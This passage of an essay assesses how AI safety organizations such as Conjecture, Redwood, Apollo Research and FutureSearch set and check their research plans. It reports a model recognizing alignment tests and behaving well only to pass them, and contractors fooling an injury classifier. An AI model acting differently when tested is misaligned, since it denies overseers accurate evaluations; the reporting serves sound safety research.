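By December 2024 the company had another plan. Leahy and Alfour (2024) described five phases in *Conjecture*, a roadmap for "cognitive software". The company would first provide Tactics, a platform for building AI applications, then a programming language for them, then ways to combine many small programs safely, then a method of teaching models one piece of knowledge at a time. Cognitive emulation was now the fifth phase, although the company had already done a fair amount of work on it. None of the first four phases had a date or a criterion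 for success.

Leahy and Alfour wrote that they were starting with tools because, over almost two years of research, poor infrastructure had slowed their staff down more than a lack of research ideas or trouble carrying them out. That is a specific observation with an obvious remedy, so this change looks more like a pivot than the one in 2023 did. The roadmap also shows the limits of affordances as a measure of progress. Tactics gives programmers a new affordance by letting them put an AI application online with one line of code. But even if thousands of firms used it to build reliable software, the companies training the most powerful models could carry on as before. Tactics also depends on language models from outside providers.

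Pace had warned in 2022 that a product might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that the company would lose its focus on alignment in the meantime. It is hard to tell from outside whether this happened. Conjecture followed the roadmap with two tutorials on building simple games in Tactics, but these are little evidence of what its researchers were doing. Conjecture's web page *Cognitive Emulation* still presented that approach in August 2026, in terms of automating "real workflows" with reliable AI.

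According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. His new job seems closer to the political route that the commenter asked about. People change jobs for many reasons, so his move doesn't show that the company's technical plan failed.

### A founder who recorded what defeated his plan

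Søren Elverlin explained in *Retrospective* why he closed his start-up, AISafety.com, after 18 months. The company had planned to automate business processes with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to collect data for alignment research in return. In November 2021, he put its chance of success at 20 percent, and he invested about $55,000 of his own money. The Long-Term Future Fund added $50,000 after an application that listed a 60 percent chance of failure. The two estimates are consistent only if there was a 20 percent chance of an outcome between success and failure, but under either estimate the plan would probably not work.

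The research depended on an assumption about GPT-3's mistakes. Suppose a customer wants delivery by a certain date and the company would just barely miss it. A person might notice that the order is very profitable and bend the rules, but Elverlin's team couldn't get GPT-3 to do this. He suspected that language models were generally unable to reason strategically, which would have affected estimates of when they would become dangerous. Experiments with GPT-4 then indicated that the mistakes probably just reflected GPT-3's limited abilities. When a reader asked how business data was supposed to help with alignment, Elverlin described this as his "now falsified" theory.

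The project shows that a weakness in one model may disappear in the next. Elverlin might have found this out sooner by giving the same tasks to GPT-2, an older model, and checking whether the mistakes became rarer as models grew. He agreed with another reader that a cheaper way to test the business side was to do the customer's work by hand at first and see whether the customer would commit. The company might then have failed faster, which he thought highly desirable.

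The company also had two commercial problems. Its main customer had started a competing project, and Microsoft was planning to add language models to its office software. Elverlin might have closed the company for these reasons even if GPT-4 had made the same mistakes as GPT-3. But he listed the three obstacles separately, so a reader can see that the research assumption failed independently of the commercial problems.

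He didn't make his theory very public while the company was running. He kept the company as stealthy as he could to avoid encouraging AI progress, which made it harder to find money and customers. Evidently, a founder can keep a theory private and still know what would refute it.

### Telling drift from a pivot or planned exploration

An outsider can usually tell planned exploration, a pivot and drift apart by comparing what an organization wrote when it started the old agenda with what it wrote when it switched. The change is planned exploration if the organization said at the start that it would try several directions and when or how it would choose between them. It is a pivot if the organization gave reasons at the time of the switch that would help another team decide whether to take up the old agenda. If the organization did neither, its agenda has drifted.

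An organization may pivot even though none of its assumptions failed, because it ran out of money or found something better to do. In that case it should say that the old agenda still looks promising, so that somebody else can continue it. "We decided to focus on our most impactful work" would not help anyone, because it is compatible with any reason for stopping.

AISafety.com passes this test easily, and so does the decision to end Refine. Conjecture's move to cognitive emulation falls between exploration and drift. The founders had said their first agenda would evolve, but not how they would choose the next one. They had published frank opinions of the old work, but a team that wanted to continue with polytopes would not have learned from those opinions whether the idea was wrong or just unfinished.

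Encultured AI also changed direction, from a video game for alignment research to health technology. In 2024 its co-founder, Andrew Critch, published a post on his theory of change for the new work. The post helps readers judge the health technology, but an argument for a new agenda doesn't necessarily explain why the old one was dropped. Somebody thinking of building a similar game would want to know whether alignment researchers had no use for Encultured's, whether it wouldn't have attracted players, or whether Critch thought health technology mattered more.

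A useful record can be very short. For the polytope work, it might have read as follows, with invented reasons:

> We expected polytopes to let researchers remove one behavior from a model without disturbing the others. After six months, we can't do this any better with polytopes than with neurons. We think the theory is right but there are too many polytopes to search through. We are stopping, and would start again if somebody found a fast way to pick out the important ones.

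It is best to write an assessment of the old agenda before the new one gets going, because people may remember the old one differently once they have something to compare it with. In November 2022, Conjecture's founders thought polytopes might still bring practical uses closer. By February 2024, Leahy was listing interpretability among the many ideas the company had tried before "many months of dead ends" led it to cognitive emulation. The harsher verdict may well have been right, but neither post explains what happened in between to justify it.

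## The dispute over judging exploratory research

In June 2023, four months after Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long evaluation of the company in the series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Much of the argument in the comments was about how to judge a research group that expects most of its ideas to fail.

Omega's main authors described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the effective altruism community. They stayed anonymous to avoid retaliation and showed Conjecture a draft before publishing. They said more than 90 percent of the evaluation came from public information and their own impressions of the company, and the rest from private sources they couldn't name. The unnamed sources hardly matter for their criticism of published research,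 because readers can judge the same posts themselves.

### Unclear hypotheses and a withheld plan

Omega focused on work that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in 2022, including the posts on simulators and polytopes. The critics thought both had unclear hypotheses and little empirical evidence, that the evidence looked cherry-picked, and that readers couldn't tell how strongly Conjecture believed each claim. They proposed the fairly low standard of a workshop paper and doubted that all of Conjecture's research combined would meet it.

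The critics gave no example to support their charge of cherry-picking. They did support the charge of overconfidence with an example, saying the simulators post claimed that a model playing a superintelligent AI would simply be superintelligent. One reader replied that the post makes no such claim. The critics' complaint about unclear hypotheses is stronger, since Conjecture's founders had themselves struggled to say what anyone could do with polytopes.

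Omega accepted that a group could start with speculation, in something like an op-ed, but wrote that it had to test its ideas eventually. The critics asked Conjecture to give its confidence in each hypothesis and to say whether the hypothesis rested on a conceptual argument, a theoretical result or an experiment. This would take a few sentences per post.

Cognitive emulation was harder to criticize because Conjecture had withheld much of the plan as hazardous information. Omega thought the project looked extremely difficult, so the details of how Conjecture would do it mattered a lot. The company's secrecy policy also kept projects separate internally, and only the chief executive could see all of them. Omega worried that staff would also struggle to evaluate the strategy, but wasn't sure how serious this was in practice.

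Conjecture's executives called the draft a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak, but said that Omega was criticizing outdated strategies and hadn't engaged with the current one. Omega answered that there was little public information to engage with. Conjecture was entitled to keep its plan secret, but it couldn't then reasonably expect outsiders to assess that plan.

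The executives also offered to debate anyone in public and to help write a questionnaire for every AI organization to answer about its plans. Omega said it didn't have time for a debate. The questionnaire was a good idea, especially if it asked what result would make an organization abandon its plan.

### Judging the process instead of the results

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought Omega was using the wrong standard. As he understood it, Conjecture had switched to two-week research sprints after the polytope project, writing up each result as preliminary and moving on if the idea didn't look promising enough. He thought it unfair to compare these reports with conference papers. He also objected to criticizing any hits-based group for its early output, "because the entire point is that you don't find a lot until you hit". He thought such criticism would push researchers toward small,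 incremental projects.

Rohin Shah asked how funders were supposed to make decisions in that case. Anybody can say that their research is hits-based, and funders can't be obliged to support everyone who does. If Hobbhahn expected Conjecture to find something important, Shah wanted him to explain why so that the critics could respond.

This is a good objection, because strong and weak teams will both usually have little to show after a few months. A funder can't distinguish between them by an early lack of results or by whether the work is called hits-based, and so needs some other evidence.

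Hobbhahn answered that the evidence was mostly in a team's process. If he had to decide whether to give Shah's own team $10 million, he would look at its past results but mainly ask whether it was likely to find good research directions in future. He thought Conjecture had reacted well to its early disappointments by working faster and looking for hits. For a team without a decade of experience, he thought its reaction to failures mattered more than whether it had failed.

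The critics were not very impressed by Conjecture's research process, from what they could see of it. They thought speed was useful but not enough. They preferred the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, had helped develop influential alignment methods before starting it. Even if Conjecture copied ARC's process exactly, the critics would still expect ARC to achieve more per person. This preference is reasonable when a founder has a track record, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two new teams without one. Neither side had data on which research processes lead to more hits.

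Hobbhahn also defended some of Conjecture's output, saying that its short reports on sparse coding and on the mathematics of weight matrices had led several independent researchers to change direction. Omega hadn't known this and counted it in the company's favor. The sparse coding work used sparse autoencoders, which later became a popular interpretability tool, though people still disagree about how useful they are. Omega had left that work out of its three representative examples, which it chose partly because Conjecture's leaders were excited about them. Apparently neither Conjecture nor its critics had singled out what may have been the company's most influential result.

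Hobbhahn changed his mind on one point other than hits-based research. He had said that publicly advising people not to work at Conjecture required extremely strong evidence. Shah replied that organizations always have a reason to recommend themselves, while hardly anyone gains by recommending against them. He added that a criticized organization will correct mistakes in the criticism, but nobody will correct excessive praise. Hobbhahn accepted that negative recommendations shouldn't need more evidence than positive ones. He went from thinking Omega's advice was unjustified to thinking it needed different wording.

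### What $10 million should buy

Omega asked Hobbhahn when funders should start to expect results, and later answered the question itself. At a generous $300,000 per employee per year, $10 million pays for about 33 person-years of work. The critics thought this was more than enough to try several approaches, and pointed out that a typical start-up raises only $0.5–1.5 million in its first round. If a group spent $10 million without a success, they would conclude that it had either grown too quickly around an unproven idea or tried several ideas that all failed. They would count either against it. They admitted that even very capable researchers might fail repeatedly, but would expect those failures to teach others something.

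Whether 33 person-years is enough depends on how often good researchers succeed. Suppose a strong team has a 5 percent chance of a hit in each person-year, a weak team has a 1 percent chance, and each person-year is independent. After *n* person-years, the chance of no hits is 0.95ⁿ for the strong team and 0.99ⁿ for the weak one. A funder who initially thinks a team is equally likely to be strong or weak can use these probabilities to revise that estimate if the team has no hits.

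| Person-years without a hit | Chance of this for a strong team | Chance of this for a weak team | Updated chance that the team is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 47% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 45% |
| 33 | 18% | 72% | 20% |

With these numbers, Omega is right that 33 fruitless person-years would be fairly strong evidence against a team. But 33 person-years was how much research the money could pay for, and Conjecture's published research had probably used much less. Hobbhahn understood that only about eight people had worked on it, and not all of them all the time. The first agenda lasted about eight months, so it took at most about five person-years. This estimate leaves out unpublished research, but the published work alone should barely have changed a funder's mind.

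The calculation also assumes that every person-year is a separate attempt. If the whole staff works on three big ideas, each with a 20 percent chance of success, a strong team will fail at all three about half the time, however many people it employs. Researchers also differ a great deal. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment?* noted that a few top people have disproportionate influence in most fields, so 33 years of work by beginners may be worth less than three by an exceptional researcher. This weakens Omega's arithmetic but supports its emphasis on track records.

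Omega cited ARC to show that it wasn't simply impatient. ARC's theory team seemed to have three members, and Omega said it would be disappointed in that team too if it had ten times as many people and had spent nearly $10 million. This is consistent with the table, in which a strong team of three has an 86 percent chance of finding nothing in a year. But Omega compared ARC's theory team with Conjecture's entire staff, about a third of whom, by Omega's own estimate, were developing products. Hobbhahn thought Conjecture's research team was only two to four times as large as ARC's.

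*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* credited ARC's Christiano with useful ideas but was very skeptical of his current mathematical research, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments. Redwood Research was a better comparison for Conjecture. It had similar funding and had also hired mostly people with no background in machine learning research, and Omega thought it had produced more novel and rigorous work. Hobbhahn partly agreed, but pointed out that about three people had done some of Conjecture's best work in two weeks. Omega replied that a fair comparison has to include the resources spent on projects that failed.

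The best part of Omega's argument is that a team can't guarantee a hit but has much more control over whether others learn anything from its failures. If it states a clear hypothesis and tests it properly, a negative result can save other researchers from trying the same thing. A long run of uninformative failures therefore reflects worse on a team than a long run without hits.

### The case for leaving exploration alone

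*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues more broadly that, with funders rewarding visible progress, most people in the field work on easy problems instead of ones that matter. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people use to check its answers is misleading. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly decides she is not making progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate between AI systems. He produces some small but tangible results, so he feels he is making progress and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's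 work will help humanity survive. If this happens across the field, most of the remaining researchers will be like Bob.

Wentworth assumed that the field is streetlighting and linked to earlier arguments instead of trying to prove it. He also accepted that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. One reader, in a later review of the post, thought much of what he called streetlighting was sensible prioritization of problems that people can make progress on. Another liked his account but thought researchers could do great work by following their curiosity without directly trying to solve alignment. This view is, if anything, a stronger reason not to ask every researcher for a theory of change.

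How Alice and Bob compare depends on what funders ask for. Bob will do much better than Alice if funders ask for results within a year. If they ask how the results would help to align a system far more capable than the people supervising it, he may have more trouble than Alice, who has at least chosen a problem she thinks stands in the way. Wentworth's argument therefore counts mainly against judging researchers by early output. A funder who asks about the later links in a theory of change might catch some of the streetlighting he complains about.

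Funders can also end exploration too soon. In the example with invented numbers, a funder who renewed grants only after a hit would drop 86 percent of strong three-person teams in the first year. Replacing them would gain little, because a team with no hits after a year still has a 47 percent chance of being strong, against 50 percent for an untried team, which would have to start from scratch. Omega accepted that a limit on patience would cut off some people who would have succeeded, but argued that money is limited and that funding independent researchers for twice as long means funding half as many.

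### Questions, budgets and stopping rules

An explorer who can't predict a result can still say what they want to find out, how much they will spend and when they will stop. Alice's grant application could have included something like this:

> We want to train a model to flag when somebody has tampered with its sensors, even if we can't detect the tampering ourselves. Two of us will spend nine months on this. We will publish each method we try, along with the simplest case where it fails. If we go three months without thinking of a new kind of method, we will stop and explain what blocked us.

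This would turn Alice's failure into something other researchers could use and give her funder a reason to value it, even though it doesn't promise a breakthrough or name a developer who will use one. She might still stop a month before having the crucial idea. Any limited budget carries that risk, but a good explanation of what blocked her would make it easier for someone else to continue.

Researchers could also choose an easier question so that they have something to report. Wentworth describes a researcher who adds a simplifying assumption and then claims the problem is impossible without it. A funder could ask an expert whether the easier question still includes the hard part of the original problem.

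Omega suggested a similar arrangement for secret plans. If Conjecture had specific reasons to think publishing the technical details would be dangerous, it could show those details to a few trusted safety researchers. The researchers could then tell the public whether the plan included a test and a date for it, without describing the method.

Finding reviewers whom both sides trust is difficult. Conjecture believed that its strategic disagreements with researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area were damaging its reputation, so it might not have accepted reviewers from there, and Omega might not have accepted reviewers chosen by Conjecture. Each side could have picked one reviewer.

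Plans shared in confidence can also leak. In August 2022, Conjecture privately discussed its strategy with a funder's team and about 15 grant advisers, and it later accused Omega of relying on those discussions. Omega denied that most of its material came from them, but removed a reference to one conversation and some details of Conjecture's growth plans. The discussions took place before Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, so they could not replace a review of the new plan.

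### Forum posts and peer review

Omega also advised Conjecture to turn its best projects into conference-level papers. The company had published nothing in peer-reviewed venues and mostly posted on the Alignment Forum. Many safety researchers think formal publication is too slow. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". A commenter on *Publish or Perish* had moved from neuroscience to writing on the forum LessWrong, and preferred forums because experts discuss posts in public but journal articles in private.

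Forum review can work well, as it did in the argument over Conjecture. Within four days, Omega had revised its recommendations, added a section on the team's track record and logged the changes. But according to the Alignment Journal, a new publication, forums often give deep expert review only to the most popular work.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, found that safety researchers outside academia gave three main reasons for avoiding machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because close colleagues often share the same assumptions and may not notice when one is missing. Transformer also reported complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.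 But peer review has serious problems too, since overworked and unpaid reviewers increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT.

AI safety as a whole still uses peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted safety papers at ten peer-reviewed venues and found 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). But these counts don't show how much work never reaches those venues. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed research, acknowledged leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many of the newer organizations publish.

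*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes formal rules to make the community less reliant on trust and reputation, including mandatory public sharing of research materials. Conjecture could hardly have followed that rule while keeping cognitive emulation secret. An exception for hazardous information would need something like Omega's trusted reviewers, because otherwise any group could use it to hide an embarrassing result.

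The Alignment Journal, a new publication, is trying to combine the speed of forums with the rigor of peer review. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in *An Alignment Journal* in March 2026. It will begin with foundational research that is hard to evaluate and doesn't suit machine learning conferences. The journal expects to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One reviewer will also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, partly to help funders understand the paper. The organizers tried these summaries at a 2025 conference and found very little of the conflict between authors and reviewers that they had feared. As of its latest update, the journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

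Reviewers will ask whether a paper is sound and deepens understanding. The editors don't think a journal can judge a paper's long-term effect on the world with much certainty, so a good review could be evidence that an organization's research is good, but not that the later steps in its theory of change will work.

The journal has its own theory of change, and its editors say the journal could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck for people seeking status. They will publish turnaround times, reviewer workloads and author satisfaction, and will continue the journal only if feedback is positive and the editorial board still thinks it does some good. They haven't said how slow or unpopular it would have to be before they closed it.

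Even a journal for work that is hard to evaluate may have to reject some of it. A commenter asked whether one such journal would accept very speculative philosophy, including ideas that weren't yet clear to their own author, and admitted that reviewers would find these especially hard to judge. One of the organizers replied that a journal that excluded the work that mattered would be pointless, but that appearing even slightly soft could hurt a new one.

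## Theories that could be checked, and what the checks measured

Most of the plans described so far lack a date, a named user or a result that would count as failure, but a few organizations have supplied at least one of these. Redwood Research set itself a target that anyone could try to refute. Apollo Research wrote down who has to act on its findings. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, attached a dated public outcome to each of 18 funding proposals in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*.

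### A filter that should never let an injury through

In August 2021, Redwood took a language model that continued fan fiction and tried to stop it from ever describing an injury. The plan in *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) was for a second model, called a classifier, to estimate the chance that each proposed continuation described an injury. The system would keep drawing new continuations until the classifier accepted one. The filtered writing also had to be good enough that people would prefer it to the unfiltered writing about half the time.

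Redwood chose injuries as a stand-in for much worse failures, like a powerful AI system deceiving people. A developer may one day have a slow but reliable way to check such a system for deception, such as asking people to think hard about each output. The developer would then need a fast classifier that never passes a dangerous output, even if it rejects many harmless ones. Redwood hoped to develop early versions of the methods for building one.

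The first goal was a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing a story in which someone was injured. Once the team knew of no unsafe outputs, it would offer a bounty to anyone who could produce one. Shlegeris wasn't sure how literally to take "never", and thought the goal was plausibly "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting", where each nine is another digit of reliability, as in 99.99 percent. He also excluded failures in which the story-writing model hadn't understood that somebody was hurt. He wasn't sure how to define these, so the exception could have excused many bad results.

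*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of adversarial training, which means looking for inputs that fool a model and then training the model on them. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, at first by hand and later with a tool that suggested word changes. The team added these passages to the training data and repeated the process. The table combines results from the preprint and the final version.

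| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated rate of injuries in filtered text | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| How often people preferred the filtered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Average time to fool the classifier with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to fool the classifier without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

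About 2.4 percent of unfiltered continuations described an injury. The classifier cut that rate roughly 800-fold with hardly any loss of quality, even before any adversarial training, because the team set it to reject anything with more than about a 0.2 percent estimated chance of describing an injury. Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier but made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The models were small and the project is now old, so these figures don't show what classifiers can do today.

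Testing on ordinary text could not have shown that the target was met. The team tested about 100,000 random continuations, and the classifier accepted about three-quarters of them. Even if none of those had contained an injury, the team could have been only 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 0.004 percent. At that rate, a system writing a million continuations a day would describe about 40 injuries a day. A deliberate search for failures was a much harder test, and the classifier failed it. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier accepted the passage, giving it a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury.

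In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote that the team had fallen well short of its target and made much less progress on alignment than it had hoped. He also regretted the tone of the first announcement, which had given a misleading impression of success. The target didn't prevent the team from overstating its results in May 2022, but it gave everyone something to compare those results with, and the correction came in September.

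A smaller claim also weakened under better testing. In the preprint, one contractor found failures about ten times as fast with the tool. For the final version, Ziegler and colleagues ran a larger test, in which the tool reduced the time needed to find a failure by only 35 to 41 percent. The two tests used different classifiers, but a result from one person would have been unreliable anyway.

### What Redwood's failure left open

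Ziegler did not think the project had shown that adversarial training doesn't work. The classifier was too small to learn much from the adversarial examples. The team had updated it only once while contractors were using the final tool, so the contractors could keep repeating the same tricks. They were told to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so most of them wrote borderline cases. Training on those did little to stop blatant failures like the exploding eyes. Rogers would call most of these problems implementation failures. Ziegler concluded only that a team making many mistakes shouldn't expect to achieve robustness.

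Ziegler also saw a problem with the task itself, because the classifier could fail simply by not understanding a passage. A bigger model would have fixed some of those failures and raised the score, but researchers would have learned little about controlling a system that misbehaves on purpose. The target was therefore a fairly good test of the filter but a poor test of whether the work would help with alignment. Ziegler wanted future tasks in which a model needs skill to do harm, such as hacking into a data center, because a model can avoid that kind of failure by not attempting the harmful act.

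*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), published late that year by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, advises researchers to pick a "North Star", a stepping-stone toward making advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and measure objectively. Researchers should then ask whether success on the proxy task would really convince them that they were closer to the North Star. This is an informal way of asking for a high likelihood ratio. If Redwood had asked before its project began whether a higher score from a bigger model would count as progress on alignment, it might have chosen a different task.

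The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with recognizing a test, misaligned behavior appeared in roughly 8 percent of cases. Here the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behavior in one current model. The researchers also have to make sure that weakening the signal didn't itself cause the misaligned behavior, which Nanda and colleagues call a core difficulty.

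The team had learned the value of proxy tasks from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured how accurately these tools could reconstruct a network's activity from a small number of concepts. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the tools to be useful. The team learned more by testing a prediction that a classifier built on these concepts would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, sparse autoencoders did no better than a signal extracted from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

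For curiosity-driven work, Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a proxy task that could confirm the finding, and moving on if researchers can't find one. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The objection is a strong one against asking for a theory of change. It is weaker against proxy tasks, because the DeepMind team would accept any falsifiable prediction that follows from a researcher's understanding, but it still applies to the two-week limit, which would have been much too short for Darwin.

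Researchers can also do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could get an excellent score and still miss all strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, treats this as the approach's main danger. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the stronger claim that researchers who seek both understanding and a better score end up pursuing only the score.

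Redwood's test checked only whether the tool worked once it was built. The Sonnet 4.5 case covers the next step in the theory of change, since Anthropic's researchers used the method in an audit before release. It doesn't show whether the method will work on much more capable models, or whether a worse result would have made Anthropic hold the model back.

### Who has to act on an audit

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) came out six months after the organization started. It covers audits of a model's behavior, internal workings, training design, release plan, and security, and of the institutions that develop and regulate AI. Its theory of change for testing a model is the easiest to follow. An auditor gets access to the model, finds a dangerous capability or a sign of misalignment, and recommends against releasing it. Someone with the power to stop the release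 then stops it.

In 2023 only the developer had that power, and it could ignore the auditor. Apollo therefore assumed that regulators would eventually require independent audits and specific action after a worrying result. It also wanted regulators to choose the auditors, because developers would favor cheap and lenient ones.

Apollo listed eight limits of auditing and eight assumptions, and warned that if the assumptions were wrong, auditing might be a poor use of people and time. It saw little point in audits whose recommendations lead to no safety measures. Listing the assumptions offers more than most of the founders' statements do, because a critic can argue that a particular assumption is false. But Apollo gave no dates, so the critic can't say when a continuing lack of regulation should count against the plan.

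There is now some evidence about several of the links. In the rationales for its forecasts, FutureSearch reports that AI companies' official evaluation documents tend to name outside partners such as Apollo or METR, another group that tests models. An AI system wrote those rationales, but anyone can check the claim by reading the documents. So developers seem to let outside auditors test their models and are willing to say so.

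It is less clear that the tests can find what matters. Apollo wrote that behavioral tests can at best show that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent, and hoped that interpretability would provide stronger evidence. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) reported that evaluations were still often limited to a model's inputs and outputs. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, behavioral tests gave a false zero and examining the model's internals exposed it, which supports both Apollo's worry and its hope. However, the people who examined the internals worked for the developer, and an outside auditor may not have that access.

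Apollo Research also expected auditors to advise governments. It sent its definitions of auditing, evaluation and similar terms, along with a description of how it tests models, to NIST, the US standards agency. The submission is an output, while the intermediate outcome would be NIST using the advice. The submission can't show whether NIST did.

The links that depend on regulators are further from completion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. They recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also called for more audit providers and stronger incentives to use them, which suggests that independent audits were not yet routine. The European Union later began enforcing its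 rules on general-purpose AI, in August 2026, which may help.

A developer's mention of Apollo in a document shows that Apollo tested the model, but not what the developer did about the result. Better evidence for this link would be a developer's statement that it delayed or changed a release because of Apollo's findings, or a regulator's order to do so. Neither would prove that the release as first planned would have caused a catastrophe.

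More auditing could increase risk if it gives people false confidence. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, the speaker warned that audits can become checkbox exercises that look like safety work but change nothing. Apollo had also listed this danger, and added that developers might do less safety work themselves if they expected auditors to catch the problems.

Apollo also acknowledged that an auditor with only a few large customers has a strong reason to please them. In November 2025 it published its norms on conflicts of interest, which may help but don't give it more customers. Two months later it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

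### Dated outcomes for 18 proposals

For every proposal, FutureSearch asked whether, by December 31, 2028, a named outside body would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after August 1, 2026. It wrote a specific version of this question for each group. In late July 2026, its research software and four AI agents found about two dozen open AI safety proposals on funding sites. FutureSearch kept 18 and left out those that didn't suit the question, such as Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness.

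For each proposal, the company's AI forecaster estimated the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested, or all of it. The estimates for giving nothing allowed for other donors stepping in, which matters because many of these groups have other funding. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches per proposal, and all 54 estimates cost $57 in total.

The forecasts are meant to estimate the effect of a donation. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee who disclosed the connection, explains why a simpler question would mislead donors. A careful donor tends to fund projects that are already likely to succeed, so a forecaster who learns that a project was funded will raise their estimate of its chances even if the money makes no difference.

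The table gives eight of the forecasts, with the size of the donation in brackets. The last column is the full request divided by the number of percentage points it adds.

| Group | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No donation | Partial | Full | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers from G7 countries outside the US, or from the European Parliament, sign its statements | 39% | 54% ($250k) | 70% ($1M) | $32k |
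| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside body uses or cites its methods for proving how a model was trained | 11% | 16% ($250k) | 27% ($2.47M) | $154k |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes report using its tools in official evaluations | 21% | 25% ($500k) | 31% ($1.96M) | $196k |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its projects | 16% | 20% ($20k) | 26% ($50k) | $5k |
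| Forethought | Two official documents cite its new research as a basis for action | 12% | 15% ($500k) | 21% ($2.9M) | $322k |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | 7% | 10% ($100k) | 15% ($450k) | $56k |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% ($150k) | 49% ($589k) | $196k |
| Tarbell Center | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 79% ($50k) | 81% ($171k) | $57k |

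ControlAI gains the most from full funding, but AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time projects for newcomers, gains the most per dollar. Neither comparison shows where a donation would reduce risk the most, because 250 signatures and two adopted projects don't reduce risk by the same amount. The figures are more useful for comparing funding levels within a single row. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points and the next $750,000 adds only 16, so a donor with several good options might stop at $250,000.

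FutureSearch chose the outcomes and wrote the criteria without contacting the applicants. Connell and Kubisch wanted the people running a program to commit to its predictions, which didn't happen here. If Forethought misses the target FutureSearch set for it in 2028, it can fairly reply that it never agreed to that target. But a group that writes its own criteria can choose easy ones.

The ControlAI forecast depends heavily on the exact criteria for counting supporters. The group claims more than 125 supporters in British legislatures and more than 30 in Canada. FutureSearch counted only sitting members of national parliaments whose names appear individually, which left about 120 to 130. To reach 250, ControlAI would need a little over four new signatures a month for 29 months. FutureSearch put the chance of success without a donation at 39 percent. Claude Code, an ordinary AI agent that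 FutureSearch gave the same question, accepted the group's own count and put the chance at 55 percent.

Claude Code did not always do worse than FutureSearch's forecaster. For the GPAI Policy Lab, it found that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, which the forecaster had missed. Claude Code gave a starting probability of 28 percent, while the forecaster gave 11 percent. That 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expects $2.47 million to add. FutureSearch says its forecaster beats all the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but it sells the forecaster, and nobody can fully score these forecasts until the end of 2028.

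The forecaster noticed that Timaeus was on the list of open proposals even though it had merged into Resolution, whose researchers had recently received large institutional funding. A donor reading old appeals could miss the merger and the funding, which explain why another $589,000 would add only three points.

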